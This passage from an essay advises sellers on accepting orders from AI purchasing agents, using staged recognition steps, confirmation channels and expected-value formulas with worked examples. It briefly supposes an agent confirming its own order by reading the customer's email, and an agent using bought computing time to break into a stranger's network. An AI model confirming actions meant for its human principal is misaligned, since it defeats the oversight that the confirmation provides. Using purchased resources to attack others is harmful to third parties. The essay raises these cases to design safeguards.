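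Loosemore, a founding partner of the consultancy Public Digital, therefore advises businesses to plan for two futures. In one, agents identify themselves and a shop can check their credentials. In the other, many don't, so the shop also has to limit what anyone can do in a session by capping spending and requiring fresh confirmation before any serious action, and it has to provide a receipt and a way to undo the action. A valid login should count as evidence that someone controls the account, but not as proof that a human took the action.

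His checklist partly conflicts with this advice, because its first step is "No signature, no entry". That rule can work on a channel built for agents, but on a shop's ordinary web pages it would block human customers, who don't sign their requests.

Limits on actions protect against thieves, confused agents and careless humans alike. The workshop's supplier could hold every first order above €2,000 for a day and let the buyer cancel in that time. A mistaken order for 480 parts would then cause a day's delay instead of a lawsuit, whether software or a tired employee placed it.

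A fresh confirmation request helps only if it reaches a person. If the shop sends it by email and the agent can read the inbox, the agent can confirm its own order. A phone prompt that requires the customer's fingerprint is safer, as long as the shop uses it only for unusual purchases.

These limits also don't restrict volume. Loosemore cites a Dutch municipality where objections to property valuations rose 400% after a company launched an AI service for filing them. Someone had to read each objection, even if it was genuine and within every limit.

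### When to accept the risk

How much a supplier should ask of an agent depends on what it stands to gain and lose. Let *g* be its gain if the other side honours the deal, *L* its loss if the deal fails and it recovers nothing, and *p* the probability of such a failure. On average, the deal brings in

(1 − *p*) × *g* − *p* × *L*

This is positive only if

*p* < *g* / (*g* + *L*)

Take two invented orders:

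- A shop makes €8 on a €40 kettle. If the sale fails, it loses the €32 that the kettle cost and about €8 in fees and handling, so *L* is €40. The threshold is 8 / 48 ≈ 16.7%.
- A supplier makes €1,000 on a €20,000 order of components. If the sale fails, it loses the €19,000 that the components cost and about €1,000 spent chasing the debt, so *L* is €20,000. The threshold is 1,000 / 21,000 ≈ 4.8%.

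The shop still makes money if it is wrong about one kettle in seven, but the supplier loses money if it is wrong about one order in twenty. The formula gives different results because the shop's gain is a fifth of its possible loss, while the supplier's is only a twentieth. The size of the order matters only in practice, because a fraudster would rather steal €20,000 of components than a kettle, which raises *p* for the larger order.

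Only failures for which the supplier cannot recover its losses count towards *p*. If an agent gets one order in ten wrong but its principal pays for nine out of ten of its mistakes, *p* is 1%. An unreliable agent with a solvent and honest principal can therefore be a better customer than a careful agent with nobody to pay for its mistakes.

### When a check is worth its cost

Checks cost money, and they turn away some honest customers. Suppose a check catches a share *d* of the bad orders, refuses a share *w* of the good ones, and costs *c* each time. For a deal that the supplier would otherwise accept, the check is worth making if

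*p* × *d* × *L* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *w* × *g*

The left side is the loss it prevents. The right side is its cost plus the profit on honest orders it refuses. Suppose that 2% of orders would fail and that the check catches 90% of those and wrongly refuses 5% of the rest. An automatic check on the kettle costs €0.50, and a phone call about the components costs €30:

| Average per order | €40 kettle | €20,000 of components |
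|---|---|---|
| Loss prevented | €0.72 | €360 |
| Profit lost on honest orders | €0.39 | €49 |
| Cost of the check | €0.50 | €30 |
| Net effect | −€0.17 | +€281 |

Both orders are well below their thresholds, so both sellers would do better to accept them unchecked than to refuse them. Calling about the components is still worthwhile, though, while checking the kettle order isn't.

A shop that counts only the fraud it prevents will set its filters too strictly, because it overlooks the honest buyers it turns away. Out of 1,000 kettle orders, this check would stop 18 of the 20 bad ones but also refuse 49 honest buyers, nearly three-quarters of all those refused. If each of these honest buyers would have bought ten more things at the same profit and now shops elsewhere, the average cost of wrong refusals rises from €0.39 to €4.31 per order.

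A check can also make an unprofitable deal profitable. If 10% of component orders from unfamiliar agents failed, the supplier would lose an average of €1,100 per order by accepting them unchecked, so it should refuse unchecked orders. With the phone call, only about 1.2% of the orders it accepted would fail, and it would make an average of €625 per order received. A supplier that can only trust all agents or ban them all would miss that profit.

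### Steps of recognition

Recognition can therefore rise in steps, with each step allowing more because the supplier knows more or can recover more:

| Step | What the seller has | What it can reasonably allow |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unidentified | A session that could be a person or an agent | Questions about price and stock, small orders paid in advance, returns |
| 2. Known operator | A valid signature and a credential for the firm that runs the agent | Larger prepaid orders and more requests per minute |
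| 3. Known principal | A credential naming the buyer, and a mandate that covers the order | Orders on credit within the mandate |
| 4. Backed order | A guarantee, insurance, or confirmation from a person through a separate channel | Orders whose failure would seriously hurt the seller |
| 5. Legal party | A law that makes the agent or its company a party | Whatever the law provides, if there are assets to collect from |

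A seller can use the threshold to choose the step an order needs. Suppose its records suggest that 8% of orders from unidentified agents fail permanently, 5% from agents with a known operator, and 2% from agents with a known principal and a mandate. The seller can sell the kettle at the first step but needs the third for the components, because the 5% failure rate at the second step is above their 4.8% threshold. A seller with no records should start with small orders and raise the limit as they turn out well.

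A seller can take every step except the last, which only a legislature or a court can take. Taking a step for one purpose doesn't commit the seller to the next, much as governments could recognize a regime de facto and still withhold recognition de jure.

Sellers that want agents to identify themselves should also never treat an identified agent worse than an unidentified one making the same request. Otherwise, as with Comet, the agent is better off not identifying itself. A seller can still bar a particular agent that has caused losses, but it should say why so that the user can switch to another agent or order in person.

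### What the threshold leaves out

The formula treats a loss of €20,000 as 500 times as bad as a loss of €40. This is reasonable for a large distributor, because its gains and losses even out over many orders, but a small supplier that would go bankrupt after one bad debt should demand more security than the formula gives.

Agents may also fail at the same time. If hundreds of purchasing agents run on the same model and an update makes it misread quantities, a supplier that normally sees 2% of orders fail might see half of them fail in one day. Capping the total credit it gives to agents that share a model would limit the supplier's losses, provided it knows which model each agent uses.

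The formula doesn't count the user's loss either. If the supplier refuses the parts order, the formula includes the supplier's lost profit but not the week that the workshop's machine may stand idle. A dominant shop may also protect its advertising income by keeping a rival's agent out. The formula would then favor a refusal that is good for the shop but bad for its customers, so it cannot justify a ban by a company of Amazon's size.

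The formula's most serious omission is harm to people outside the deal. Suppose an agent pays €40 in advance for computing time, and the provider makes a profit of €8. The agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of using the computers to break into a stranger's network and do €20,000 of damage. The provider has no risk of not being paid, so under the formula it should accept. But the expected damage to the stranger is €20, more than twice the provider's profit. If the law made the provider pay half of such damage whenever it had not checked who was behind the agent, an unchecked sale would earn it €8 but cost it €10 on average, which would give it a reason to check.
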